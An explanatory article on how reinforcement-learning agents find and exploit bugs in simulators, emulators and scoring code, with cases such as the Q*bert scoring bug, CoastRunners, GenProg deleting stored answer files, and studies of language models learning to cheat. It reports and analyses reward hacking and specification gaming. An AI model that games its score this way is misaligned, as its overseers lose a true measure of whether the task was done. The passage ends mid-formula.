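# Simulator and emulator bugs found by exploring agents

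## Simulators, emulators and what counts as a flaw in them

Agents that search for high scores sometimes find bugs in the software they train in. In machine learning, an agent is a program that acts in some world and receives a score for what it does. Researchers mostly train agents in software worlds such as video games and robot simulations, all of which contain mistakes. An agent that tries enough different behaviours will occasionally find one that scores points by exploiting a mistake, and because training favours whatever scores well, the agent keeps doing it. In the Atari game Q*bert, an agent scored nearly a million points on a level that should already have ended. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, players learned to ride on top of boxes.

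Such reports go back at least to the 1990s. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, and sorts them into four groups, one of which is exploited bugs. The anecdotes make the idea of a bug look simpler than it is. To say that an agent exploited a bug, you need to know which part of the software misbehaved and what it should have done instead, and there is often more than one reasonable answer to the second question.

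### Agents and the software they train in

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train such agents. The agent observes its world, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt, from a starting state to some end condition. Nobody tells the agent which actions are good, so it has to explore by trying behaviour whose result it does not yet know. It can do this simply by pressing buttons at random. The environment is everything that the agent acts on and that determines its score: the simulated world, the interface to it and the scoring code. Evolutionary methods work in the same environments but are cruder. They make many altered copies of a program or policy, give each a score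 (its "fitness") and breed from the best.

Atari games illustrate these terms. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) turned several dozen games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, into a common test for agents. The agent sees the game's screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and chooses one of 18 joystick actions. Its reward at each step is typically the change in score since the last frame. An episode begins on the first frame after a reset and ends when the game does. A policy for such a game maps pixels to joystick actions. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a network with about 1.7 million adjustable parameters that picks an action based on the last four processed screens.

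Bellemare and colleagues liked these games partly because other people had made them for human players, so no experimenter could have biased them towards a favourite method. This also means that the person who wrote the game is not the person who sets the agent's task, and the two may have different ideas of what the game is for.

Training happens in software because it takes many attempts. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) notes that learning on a real robot is slow and can damage it, and that a half-trained policy may do something unsafe. Software also runs faster than the system it imitates. An Atari 2600 draws 60 frames a second, while the Arcade Learning Environment can run at up to 6,000. The paper's exploration program, also called Go-Explore, needed an average of 640 million frames to finish the first level of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, counting only the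 runs that finished it. That would take about 123 days of uninterrupted play on a real console, but a single machine with 22 processor cores did it in under eleven hours.

A simulator computes how a modelled world changes from one moment to the next. A common example is the physics engine, which calculates how solid bodies move and what happens when they collide. An emulator reproduces a particular machine so that the original program runs on it unchanged. The Arcade Learning Environment is built on Stella, an emulator that, according to *CALE* (2024), enthusiasts had been using to play Atari games without the original hardware. A simulator is always an approximation, and its author decides how rough to make it, whereas an emulator is meant to match its machine exactly, including the machine's quirks.

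### Where a flaw can sit

*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes how the Atari set-up handles a joystick press, and something can go wrong at every step. A layer of code written for the agent checks the action and passes it to Stella. Stella runs the game, two to four kilobytes of code copied from the cartridge, for another frame. It returns the resulting screen and the contents of the console's memory to the outer layer, which works out the score and whether the game has ended.

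The original programmer may have made an error in the game itself. Ecoffet and colleagues' program found one in Montezuma's Revenge, where a certain sequence of moves keeps the player in a treasure room permanently. The error can also lie in the general-purpose game engine that many later games use. During the development of NERO, a 2005 game in which robots evolve while people play, the robots kept evolving a wiggle that let them climb vertical walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in the game's engine, Torque.

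An emulator that reproduces the console's processor wrongly might show the agent exactly the same screen as a faulty cartridge would. Nobody can tell the two apart from the agent's behaviour, so somebody has to play the same sequence of button presses on a real console and watch what happens.

In simulated engineering, the physics code takes the place of the cartridge, and its errors tend to be arithmetic. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for the cable system that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a long search but got nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The evolved controllers braked so violently that the number for the force grew too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, and the controllers received top scores.

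The interface between agent and world is easier to overlook. To save computation, Atari researchers commonly let the agent see and act on only every fourth frame. In Space Invaders, this hides the enemy's lasers even though the game draws them, so Chrabaszcz and colleagues followed earlier practice and used every third frame for that game. Ecoffet and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried reading the player's position in Montezuma's Revenge from the console's memory. While the screen is black between rooms, the game updates the room number and the player's coordinates at different moments, so the two are inconsistent for a few frames. They took the position from the pixels instead.

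On the action side, Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin whose students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, could output moves with enormous coordinates, and it evolved to open on a square extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited the game.

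The scoring code can also be flawed. GenProg repairs programs by evolving changes to their code, and it scores each repaired program by how many tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and then it and every other candidate in the population received perfect scores.

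### Four references

A program does whatever its code makes it do, so it can only be wrong in comparison with something else. Here, a flaw is a departure of the environment from a stated reference, and an exploit is a behaviour that gains score by relying on a flaw. The four references in the table cover the cases in the literature fairly well. The "designer" in the last row is whoever sets the agent's task, who may have no connection to the game's author.

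| Reference | What counts as a departure | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The author's rules | The program does something that its own author did not mean the rules to allow | The manual, the author's word, how the game behaves everywhere else |
| The original machine | The emulator and the machine respond differently to the same inputs | Play identical inputs on both |
| Physical law | Simulated bodies do what real ones cannot | Measure energy, momentum and contact between bodies |
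| The designer's task | The score rises while the task stays undone | Compare high-scoring runs with a statement of the task |

Software testers look for failures in physics engines by comparing simulated behaviour with physical law. In *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) define a physics failure as an observable deviation from established physical principles. They gathered 500 video clips of such failures, mostly from games, and sorted them into 17 categories. Violations of gravity account for 40 per cent. One clip shows a police car hovering above a city street. Li and colleagues note that detecting these failures automatically is difficult partly because a detector has to distinguish them from intended behaviour. In a science-fiction game, for example, a hovering car could violate the law of gravity and still behave as its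 designer intended.

An emulator's behaviour can also be right by one standard and wrong by another. If an emulator perfectly reproduces a bug in a cartridge, the game breaks its author's rules but the emulator matches the original machine. Correcting the bug would make the game follow those rules, but the emulator would no longer match the machine. A bug that an agent finds in an emulated game is therefore not necessarily a bug in the emulator, because a faithful emulator should reproduce the game's bugs.

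Lehman and colleagues describe an argument in which the two sides were judging a result against different references without noticing. William Punch and some physicists were using evolutionary search to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scored by the physicists' own energy formula. The search put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team replied, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge condition?" Both complaints were fair, because the search had done what the formula rewarded, and the formula departed from physical law when atoms overlapped. The physicists patched the formula, the search produced a result that broke another law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

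The Atari game Tennis can reward unwanted behaviour even when the cartridge runs as written and the emulator reproduces it correctly. A player who never serves never loses a point, so an agent could hold the ball for ever and the episode would never end. Bellemare and colleagues therefore gave their software the option of ending an episode after a set number of frames. In their experiments, doing nothing still scored better in Tennis than any of their learning agents. If the designer wanted the agent to play tennis, the score was a poor measure of that.

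### Three behaviours that look like exploits

In Breakout, the player bats a ball against a wall of bricks and scores for each brick knocked out. Trained agents often learn to open a hole at one side of the wall and send the ball through it, which scores many points in a short time. Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw their best evolved policy do this and noted that the best agents trained by reinforcement learning play much the same way. The tunnel is a strategy within the rules, although people who see it for the first time tend to suspect a cheat. Bricks still vanish when the ball hits them, the ball still rebounds from the rest as it would on a real console, and the high score is what the designer asked for. Physical realism is not at issue, since Breakout was never presented as a model of real balls. The policy that found the tunnel soon lost with few points when it started from slightly different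 conditions, but that is a fault in the policy, not the environment.

In Pitfall, the player runs and jumps through 255 screens of hazards, and a player who loses a life reappears at a fixed spot on the left of the current screen. An agent that enters from the right and promptly dies therefore gets past whatever lay in between. Ecoffet and colleagues call this "a form of teleportation". They could have prevented it by ending the episode at the first death, as they did in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player returns to the point of entry and dying gains the agent nothing. In Pitfall they let the episode run until the game was over, partly because the jump to a fixed spot did not confuse their method of tracking rooms and partly because death gave the agent extra options.

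As far as anyone can tell, the manoeuvre follows the rules the game's programmer wrote. The programmer had to put the player somewhere after a death, chose the left edge, and took away a life. The manoeuvre also fits the task that Ecoffet and colleagues set, which was to score as highly as possible before the game ended. If the task had been to get past every hazard alive, the same manoeuvre would have been an exploit, and the fix would have been to change the definition of an episode, not the cartridge. Some researchers end an episode at the first death, and others end it when the game is over. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also kept episodes going after a death, so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives.

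CoastRunners, the best-known of the three, is a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress round it. OpenAI trained an agent on the game's score and described the outcome in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, repeatedly knocking over three targets and timing each loop so that they had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

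It is hard to find a bug in the game by its author's rules, though people often describe this as one. The targets reappear and give points as programmed, and a human player could circle the lagoon too. The agent's behavior departs from the task the designer intended. OpenAI wanted a test of racing, and admits in its post that it had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. This assumption was common. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) had remarked that most Atari games show a score "which can be interpreted as a reward without issue". That remark covered only Atari games, and Tennis suggests it was optimistic even for those.

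Designers also have a practical reason to use a score like this one. As Booth, Knox and colleagues point out, the measure that matches a task is often sparse, for example 1 for success and 0 for everything else. An agent that acts at random may never finish a race, so it would have nothing to learn from. Designers therefore substitute a more frequent reward, usually found by trial and error, and each substitution risks a mismatch between the score and the task.

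### Whether "bug" means more than "unwanted"

A sceptic might say that people simply call a result a bug when they dislike it and clever when they like it. Lehman and colleagues' collection lends this view some support. In one of its stories, researchers wanted the fastest gait for a simulated six-legged robot for every possible combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They thought the combination in which no foot ever touched the ground was impossible, but the search produced a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The elbow walk and GenProg's empty list both satisfied the written measure in a way that nobody had foreseen, yet the collection files the walk under valid solutions and the list under misspecified fitness functions. The sceptic could conclude that the researchers were just pleased with one and annoyed by the other.

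Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) partly agree with the sceptic in *Specification gaming*, which discusses behaviour that satisfies the literal objective but not its purpose. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's underside, so it turned the red block upside down. They argue that exploiting such a loophole is a good sign if the aim is to evaluate the learning algorithm, but a failure if somebody wants the blocks stacked. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable and say that there is no objective way to distinguish between them.

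Whether a behaviour is unwanted is a separate question from whether it relies on a flaw. In the submarine game Seaquest, most of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' runs settled on a policy that dives to the sea floor, fires left and right and soon dies for lack of oxygen. Nobody wanted that policy, but the environment was working as it should. The Q*bert score was a record that its discoverers were happy to report, yet it relied on a flaw, because a level that fails to end departs from the game's rules.

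Three of the four references do not depend on what the experimenter wanted. Feldt's force calculation returned zero for an enormous force, which would have been wrong even if he had liked the result. Differences between an emulator and a console also exist regardless of the experimenter's wishes. The game author's rules do depend on a person's intention, but the author settled them before any agent played the game. Evidence of that intention can be thin, particularly for an old game with a short manual, so some cases will probably stay open.

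The sceptic has a point about the designer's task, since a task is just what somebody wants. But the definition requires only that the want be recorded independently of the result, which is enough to distinguish the robot from the sorting program. The researchers had asked for a robot that walks fast without putting its feet down, and the robot that walked on its elbows did that. GenProg's task was to repair a program that sorts numbers, and a program that always returns an empty list does not sort them.

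Krakovna and colleagues group simulator bugs with badly chosen rewards because in both cases the designer made a false assumption, either about the physics or about the reward. This is a persuasive account of how designers go wrong, but it is less helpful to someone who has to fix the environment. Feldt needed to fix an overflow in the force calculation, whereas OpenAI would have found nothing to correct in the code of CoastRunners.

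## How search finds a flaw and keeps using it

An agent comes to exploit a flaw in two steps, discovery and amplification, which are controlled by different features of the environment. Discovery happens when at least one episode runs into the flaw. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the policy, then amplifies the behaviour by making it common. Without amplification, one freak score among a million episodes would hardly matter.

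### Discovery

Suppose each episode has the same probability p of touching a particular flaw, independently of the others. One episode misses it with probability 1 − p, and n episodes all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a flaw came up in one episode in a million, a tester who played the game a hundred times would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing it. A training run would have about an 80 per cent chance of encountering it within 1.6 million episodes, and a 95 per cent chance within 3 million.

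The size of p depends largely on how many actions must be right in a row. An Atari agent that picks among its 18 actions at random has about a 1 in 1.9 million (18⁵) chance of making five particular choices in a row from a given moment, and each further choice divides that chance by 18. Random play can therefore reach flaws that need a handful of exact actions, but practically never those that need twenty.

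The formula is only a rough guide, because p changes as the agent learns. An agent that learns to survive until the third level starts to run into flaws there, and it stops running into others as its habits settle. The episodes also may not be independent. A fixed policy in a game without randomness plays the same episode every time, so a million repetitions count as one attempt.

Sometimes an agent learns a trick from its training data instead of discovering it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. Even when only 1 per cent of the examples showed cheating on the task, the models learned to cheat, and the cheating resurfaced during reinforcement learning.

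### Amplification

Reinforcement learning generally makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than usual. If the share of episodes that use an exploit doubled with each update, it would grow from one in a million to more than half in 19 updates. Real growth is less regular, and the effect of a single success can fade before the agent repeats the exploit. Evolutionary methods can be much faster, because one variant with an unusually high score may become the parent of the next generation.

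The quickest agent to adopt an exploit is probably the Brute, a deliberately crude program that Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) describe in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. It records every sequence of actions it has tried, replays the best one so far and occasionally inserts a random action, which may improve the result. In a game without randomness, a sequence that worked once will always work, so the Brute can reuse an exploit after finding it once.

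For search to keep using a flaw, the flaw must also raise the score. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) removed the time limit and found that the tank game BattleZone consistently got stuck. More than 20 hours of random actions neither scored a point nor ended the game. The agents had found a flaw but could not exploit it, because it did not raise the score. Even so, one such episode was enough to hamper a whole training run.

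Something similar to amplification can happen without any change to the policy. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports tests of five language models on text-based games. When the models kept a memory from one game to the next, cheating tended to recur once it had started.

### Why the best scores contain the most error

The measured score of a trajectory (one complete run of states and actions) is its true value plus an error. The true value is the score the trajectory would get in an environment without flaws. The eight trajectories below are invented, and their errors add up to zero, so the simulator's scores are correct on average.

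| Trajectory | True value | Error | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 20 | +60 | 80 |
| B | 68 | +2 | 70 |
| D | 60 | +6 | 66 |
| A | 70 | −5 | 65 |
| C | 64 | −2 | 62 |
| E | 55 | −1 | 54 |
| F | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| H | 65 | −60 | 5 |

An optimiser that keeps the three highest measured scores keeps G, B and D, all of which have errors in their favour. Their average true value is 49.3, lower than the 56.5 expected from picking at random. The optimiser also discards H, a good solution whose score is too low because of a flaw as large as G's. Researchers will probably never hear about H, and the flaws they do hear about are mostly ones that raise scores.

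Roboticists have a name for this effect. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it simulation optimisation bias. They consider a policy trained on a random sample of simulators that differ in properties such as mass and friction. Let J(θ) be the true expected score of a policy with parameters θ, and Ĵ(θ) its average score over the sample. They show that

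E[max Ĵ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

where E is the average over all the samples that could have been drawn and each maximum is over all policies. This holds even though Ĵ is correct on average for any one policy. In every sample, the highest measured score is at least as high as the measured score of the truly best policy. That policy's measured score averages out to its true score, so the highest measured score cannot average any less.

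Muratore and colleagues also show that the expected overestimate does not grow, and generally shrinks, as the sample gets larger. A larger sample can therefore help with errors that differ from one simulator to the next, but not with a bug in code that all the simulators share. An overflow like the one in Feldt's aircraft-braking program would be present in every copy, so averaging would not remove it.

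The argument also applies to errors that are not bugs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward for a language model in much the same way, into how acceptable an answer really is and a spurious feature that people's recorded preferences happened to favour. In its example, training on this reward makes the answers less acceptable, although the reward had looked predictive beforehand.

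Some experimental evidence also comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which trained agents on deliberately imperfect rewards and measured how well these correlated with the intended rewards. The correlation generally fell over the course of training, though it usually stayed high. A high correlation evidently gives little protection, because it describes typical behaviour and an optimiser searches for extremes.

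Researchers often try many settings of the learning algorithm and keep whichever scores best. A team that tries 100 settings this way runs 100 times as many episodes and selects for the highest measured score a second time. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* describes a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, that broke its simulator in a run with optimised settings.

### What different kinds of exploration reach

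The simplest way to explore is to follow the current policy but occasionally take a random action. If this happens 5 per cent of the time and there are 18 actions, the chance of randomly choosing a particular action at a given step is 1 in 360. The chance of randomly choosing a particular sequence of three is about 1 in 47 million. This method therefore finds flaws a step or two away from what the agent already does. Random actions can also end an episode early. Machado and colleagues point out that in Q*bert a single wrong move can send the player off the edge of the pyramid.

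Parameter noise changes the policy's weights for a whole episode, as in the evolution strategies that found the Q*bert scoring bug. If the altered policy drifts left, it will tend to do so throughout, so it can reach a flaw that requires repeating the same odd action hundreds of times. Independent random actions would almost never repeat it that often. Parameter noise is presumably worse at producing a single odd button press in an otherwise normal game.

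Curiosity rewards encourage an agent to reach situations that it predicts badly. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put agents in a nine-room maze with a reward only in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, but agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. Curiosity would presumably have made a flaw at the far end of the maze just as much easier to find.

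A glitch is also unpredictable almost by definition, so curiosity can draw an agent towards it even if it gives no points. Plain noise can attract an agent in the same way. When Burda and colleagues added a television to the maze and let the agent change the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still eventually reached the goal.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of states it has already reached and starts new attempts from them. Suppose a flaw lies behind three obstacles, and random play gets past each one once in 1,000 tries. An agent that always starts from the beginning needs about a billion tries on average, while one that can save its position after each obstacle needs about 3,000. This only works if the rules for choosing which states to archive cover each of those positions.

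Competition between agents changes which behaviours succeed. In hide-and-seek, riding on boxes became useful to the seekers because the hiders had learned to shut themselves in. Competition also makes the opponent part of the environment, so an agent can exploit the opponent's flaws. Distant moves helped the evolved five-in-a-row program only because they crashed its opponents.

### Determinism, episode length and reward clipping

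The original Arcade Learning Environment was fully deterministic, so the same actions from the start always gave the same result. This mainly helps an agent keep using a flaw after finding it, because the agent can replay a lucky sequence without any model of why it worked. Machado and colleagues measured the effect of determinism with sticky actions, which repeat the agent's previous action in place of its new one 25 per cent of the time. In Asterix, the average score of the Brute, an algorithm that replays action sequences, fell from 6,909 to 308. The score of DQN, a standard learning algorithm that reacts to the screen, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

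An exploit that needs ten changes of action, each on an exact frame, would work about 6 per cent of the time under sticky actions (0.75¹⁰). With twenty changes, that falls to 0.3 per cent. Sticky actions might barely affect an exploit that tolerates some delay.

Random starting points are a weaker remedy. According to *First return, then explore* (2020), an early method began each game with up to 30 do-nothing actions. That gives at most 31 openings, and the game is still deterministic after each one. Machado and colleagues warn that agents can still exploit bugs that depend on perfect timing, citing Q*bert as an example.

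Longer episodes give the agent more chances to trigger a flaw. If the three random deviations in a row from the earlier example worked at any point in the game, the chance of triggering the flaw in a five-minute Atari episode would be roughly 1 in 10,000, given about 4,500 decisions when the agent acts on every fourth frame. In a 30-minute episode, it would be about 1 in 1,700. Some flaws appear only late in a long game. Burda and colleagues had two curious agents play Pong against each other, and their rallies eventually became so long that the screen began cycling through background colours and the game stopped responding. They attribute this to the emulator, though the bug could also be in the cartridge.

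Toromanoff and colleagues want to abolish the usual time limits, partly because human records take hours of play. They would end an episode only after five minutes without reward (or, in practice, after 100 hours). This rule solves the problem in BattleZone but not in Bank Heist, where their agent found a bonus that reappeared whenever the agent changed level. It spent the rest of training collecting that bonus, which reset the five-minute clock each time. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) opposes unlimited episodes for a similar reason, since an agent can repeat the same loop for ever in games like Kangaroo, and favours a 30-minute limit.

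Reward clipping changes which flaws are worth exploiting. Atari games award points on very different scales, so many researchers limit every reward to between −1 and 1 before the agent learns from it. Because clipping limits the size of each reward but not the number of rewards, a bug that gives a million points once is worth 1, while a bug that gives one point every second is worth 1,800 over half an hour. Toromanoff and colleagues saw this effect in Bowling, where ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300. Clipping reduces that reward to 1, so their agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one.

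Clipping rewards can also leave an agent with little incentive to avoid a flaw that lowers its score. In Asterix, the score resets to zero when it reaches a million, which gives the agent a reward of minus one million. Clipping changes that reward to −1. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent was playing almost perfectly while its reported scores swung between zero and a million.

### Does better exploration find more flaws?

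People who work with these systems often assume that it does. The argument needs four premises:

1. The environment contains flaws that would raise the score.
2. Weak exploration seldom touches some of them.
3. Better exploration touches those flaws more often.
4. The exploit, once found, outscores everything else the agent has found.

If all four hold, better explorers will end up using more exploits. Few would dispute that complicated software contains flaws, some of them hard to reach. The maze experiment makes it plausible that better exploration reaches more of them, since the reward in the last room could just as well have come from a bug. But an explorer can also be better because it is better directed. An agent that goes straight to the intended solution, perhaps because it has watched people play, may encounter fewer flaws than one that wanders.

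The last premise is the weakest, because a good explorer also finds more legitimate solutions, which could score higher than the exploit. In the invented table, a legitimate trajectory worth 90 would displace trajectory G. In Kangaroo, Toromanoff and colleagues' agent collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next, which they blame on poor exploration. Better exploration therefore seems likely to discover more flaws, but better explorers won't necessarily exploit more of them.

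The published anecdotes don't show how often search exploits a flaw, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. They also aren't a representative sample of exploits. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on their field's mailing lists and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection from 90 submissions. A small exploit, such as a robot gaining 2 per cent from a rounding error, is less likely to be submitted, and the robot's designers may never notice it. Most of the surprises had never been published, because researchers usually fix the bug and carry on. Even the warning about Q*bert in Machado and colleagues' paper rests on a personal communication.

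Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, compared five learning algorithms in 15 environments. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes and judged that 21.3 per cent involved reward hacking, which the paper uses as a broad term for scoring well without doing the task. The rate was highest for A3C, at 26.4 per cent, and lowest for SAC, at 17.8 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to A3C's more aggressive exploration, but they did not vary exploration on its own.

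There are other reasons to be cautious about this result. Three kinds of behaviour that need not involve any bug make up about 90 per cent of the labelled cases, so bug exploitation accounts for at most about 2 per cent of episodes. Three of the environments were built to provoke hacking. The paper also describes the same 2,156 episodes as "non-hacking" in another passage.

Pan and colleagues offer better evidence about the effect of capability. They wrote nine imperfect rewards for four environments, including a traffic simulator and the Atari game Riverraid, and varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In five of the nine cases, the researchers' intended reward fell as the agents improved on the one they were given, abruptly in four of them. One of the imperfect rewards was the average speed of traffic where a slip road joins a motorway. Small networks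 learned to merge their cars smoothly, but larger ones stopped them on the slip road for good, which kept the main road fast and left the passengers stranded. Giving the agents finer control over the cars' acceleration also lowered the intended reward.

But Pan and colleagues wrote these flaws into the rewards that agents receive at every step, so the agents didn't have to find them by chance. Their experiment mostly tests how far agents exploit a known flaw. The one unplanned bug appeared in Riverraid, where they rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting. Some agents found a way to halt the plane at the start of the level while the simulator kept running, and so kept collecting the survival reward. Larger networks generally did better in Riverraid on both rewards, so it isn't among the five bad cases. Pan and colleagues don't say whether larger networks were more likely to find the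 bug.

A direct test would keep the games fixed, change only the method of exploration, and have people watch recordings of the high-scoring runs for flaws that nobody had planted. This would require a lot of computation and human review. Toromanoff and colleagues estimate that training one agent on each of 61 Atari games takes more than a year on a single graphics processor.

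## The Q*bert scoring bug found by evolution strategies

Chrabaszcz and colleagues came across the Q*bert bug by accident while testing whether a very simple evolution strategy from the 1970s could match a more elaborate one that OpenAI researchers had published in 2017. Overall, the two methods did about equally well. But one of the simple strategy's runs ended with a policy that sometimes scored nearly a million points. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous state of the art was around 24,000.

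### The canonical evolution strategy

The policy network's parameters, about 1.7 million of them, form one long list of numbers, θ. Each iteration of the simple ("canonical") version has four steps:

1. Make 798 variants of the current policy by adding random noise to every parameter. Variant i has the parameters θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of random draws from a normal distribution and σ sets the size of the changes.
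2. Let each variant play one episode and record its score.
3. Sort the variants by score and discard all but the top 50.
4. Average the noise of those 50, giving more weight to the better ranks, and add σ times that average to θ.

The weight of the variant in rank i is

wᵢ = (ln 50.5 − ln i) / Σⱼ (ln 50.5 − ln j)

where the sum runs over j from 1 to 50. For the best variant the numerator is 3.92 and the sum is 47.6, so its weight is about 8.2 per cent. The second gets 6.8 per cent, the tenth 3.4 per cent and the fiftieth 0.02 per cent.

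The formula weights variants by rank, not score, so a top variant that scores a million points by luck gets the same 8 per cent as one that beats the runner-up by 25 points. The policy then moves about a twelfth of the way towards the lucky variant, which may well not be far enough to reproduce what it did. Some evolutionary methods would make that variant the sole parent of the next generation, but this one needs several variants to hit the same bug before the exploit can take hold. The top ten ranks carry half the total weight, so ten such variants out of 798 would largely decide where the policy goes next.

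The network always takes the action with the highest output, so a given variant never presses a button at random. It also contains a normalising step, borrowed from OpenAI's version, which makes its output more sensitive to small changes in the parameters. Chrabaszcz and colleagues originally included a rule for adjusting σ, but dropped it because they could run at most a few thousand iterations, too few for the rule to make a noticeable difference.

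### The experiment

The team tested each algorithm on eight Atari games, with three training runs per game. Each run used 400 processors for ten hours. One processor tested the current policy and the other 399 played two variants each, for a total of 798. OpenAI had not released its Atari code, so the team rewrote OpenAI's algorithm with the company's help.

Three scoring choices matter for what followed. The team did not clip rewards, so a large bonus counted in full. Episodes continued after the agent lost a life, and they lasted at most 25,000 decisions, which is 100,000 frames, or nearly 28 minutes of play on a real console.

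Each finished policy then played 30 evaluation episodes, starting every episode with up to 30 do-nothing actions to vary the opening. The table gives the mean and spread of the Q*bert scores. The training times are the paper's labels, which convert the work into hours on 800 processors.

| Algorithm and training time | Best run | Middle run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's strategy, 1 hour | 8,275 ± 0 | 1,400 ± 0 | 1,250 ± 0 |
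| Canonical strategy, 1 hour | 8,000 ± 0 | 6,625 ± 0 | 5,850 ± 0 |
| OpenAI's strategy, 5 hours | 12,775 ± 0 | 5,075 ± 0 | 4,300 ± 0 |
| Canonical strategy, 5 hours | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,137 ± 4,094 |

Most of these policies got exactly the same score 30 times in a row, despite the varied openings. The exception at the bottom left found the scoring bug. None of the policies saved at the one-hour mark shows any sign of exploiting the bug, so the exploit probably emerged later in training.

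The canonical strategy found the bug in one of three runs and OpenAI's found it in none of three, but this is no evidence that the canonical strategy explores better. Across all eight games, it did significantly better than OpenAI's in 9 of 24 comparisons and significantly worse in 7. Chrabaszcz and colleagues suggest only that evolution strategies can explore better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

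### Baiting the snake

The agents played Parker Brothers' Atari 2600 version of Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour. According to the game's manual (Parker Brothers, 1983), each cube that reaches its target colour is worth 25 points. Completing the pyramid earns a bonus of 3,100 points and starts the next round. A snake called Coily chases the player, who starts with four lives and loses one by hopping off the edge. The player can escape safely on flying discs beside the pyramid. If Coily is close behind when the player does this, Coily jumps too and falls, which earns 500 points.

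One of the evolved policies found a way to get those 500 points without using a disc. It collected some points at the start, then stopped trying to complete the level and waited for Coily to come close. When Coily was near, it jumped off the edge. Coily followed, the agent reappeared on the pyramid, and the cycle began again.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues say the agent loses a life but earns enough points from killing the enemy to win an extra one, and they do not call this a bug. Lehman and colleagues, including Chrabaszcz and Hutter, describe it as a known bug in which the game, for some reason, does not count the jump as a lost life.

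The manual supports the later account. It awards extra lives for completed rounds, one after the first five and then one for every four, and mentions none for points. An agent that never finishes the pyramid should therefore run out of lives. Players also knew the trick. In a thread that mckafka99 (2018) started on AtariAge, a retro console forum, the user FujiSkunk explained that if you jump off the top cube just as Coily lands on it, Coily follows and your death doesn't count against you. FujiSkunk said this worked every time.

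The baiting loop probably relies on a flaw too, by the author's rules, since according to the manual a player who hops off the side loses a life. Ending the episode at the first death would stop the loop if the agent really lost a life each time, but if the game never deducts the life, an environment that relies on the game's own count of lives wouldn't detect a death.

### The blinking pyramid

The million-point policy finished the first pyramid, then hopped from cube to cube, apparently at random. The second round should have started, but the cubes began to blink and the score rose rapidly until the episode reached its time limit.

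The agent scored close to a million points in at most 100,000 frames, or about ten points per frame. To score as much by baiting Coily, it would have to kill him about 1,950 times in 28 minutes, or more than once a second. Reward clipping probably wouldn't have removed the incentive to exploit the bug if the points arrive in a steady stream of small amounts.

Lehman and colleagues add that the game's counter rolls over to zero after 99,999, so it must have done this many times. The environment evidently handled this better than the similar reset in Asterix. If it had subtracted each displayed score from the next, each rollover would have cancelled nearly all the points gained since the last one, and the total could never have passed 99,999. Either it corrected for the rollover or it read a counter with more digits than the screen shows.

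The policy could not trigger the bug reliably. It scored low in 22 of the 30 evaluation episodes, which used the same network and differed only in their openings. This did little to hinder training, because the algorithm scored each variant on a single episode. A variant that triggered the bug one time in four would sometimes rank near the top, and its score from that one episode would not reflect how often it failed.

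### What the average hides

The reported score for this policy, 263,242 ± 433,050, looks odd because the spread is larger than the mean. Suppose a share q of episodes hits an exploit and scores X, while the rest score R. Then

mean = R + q(X − R)

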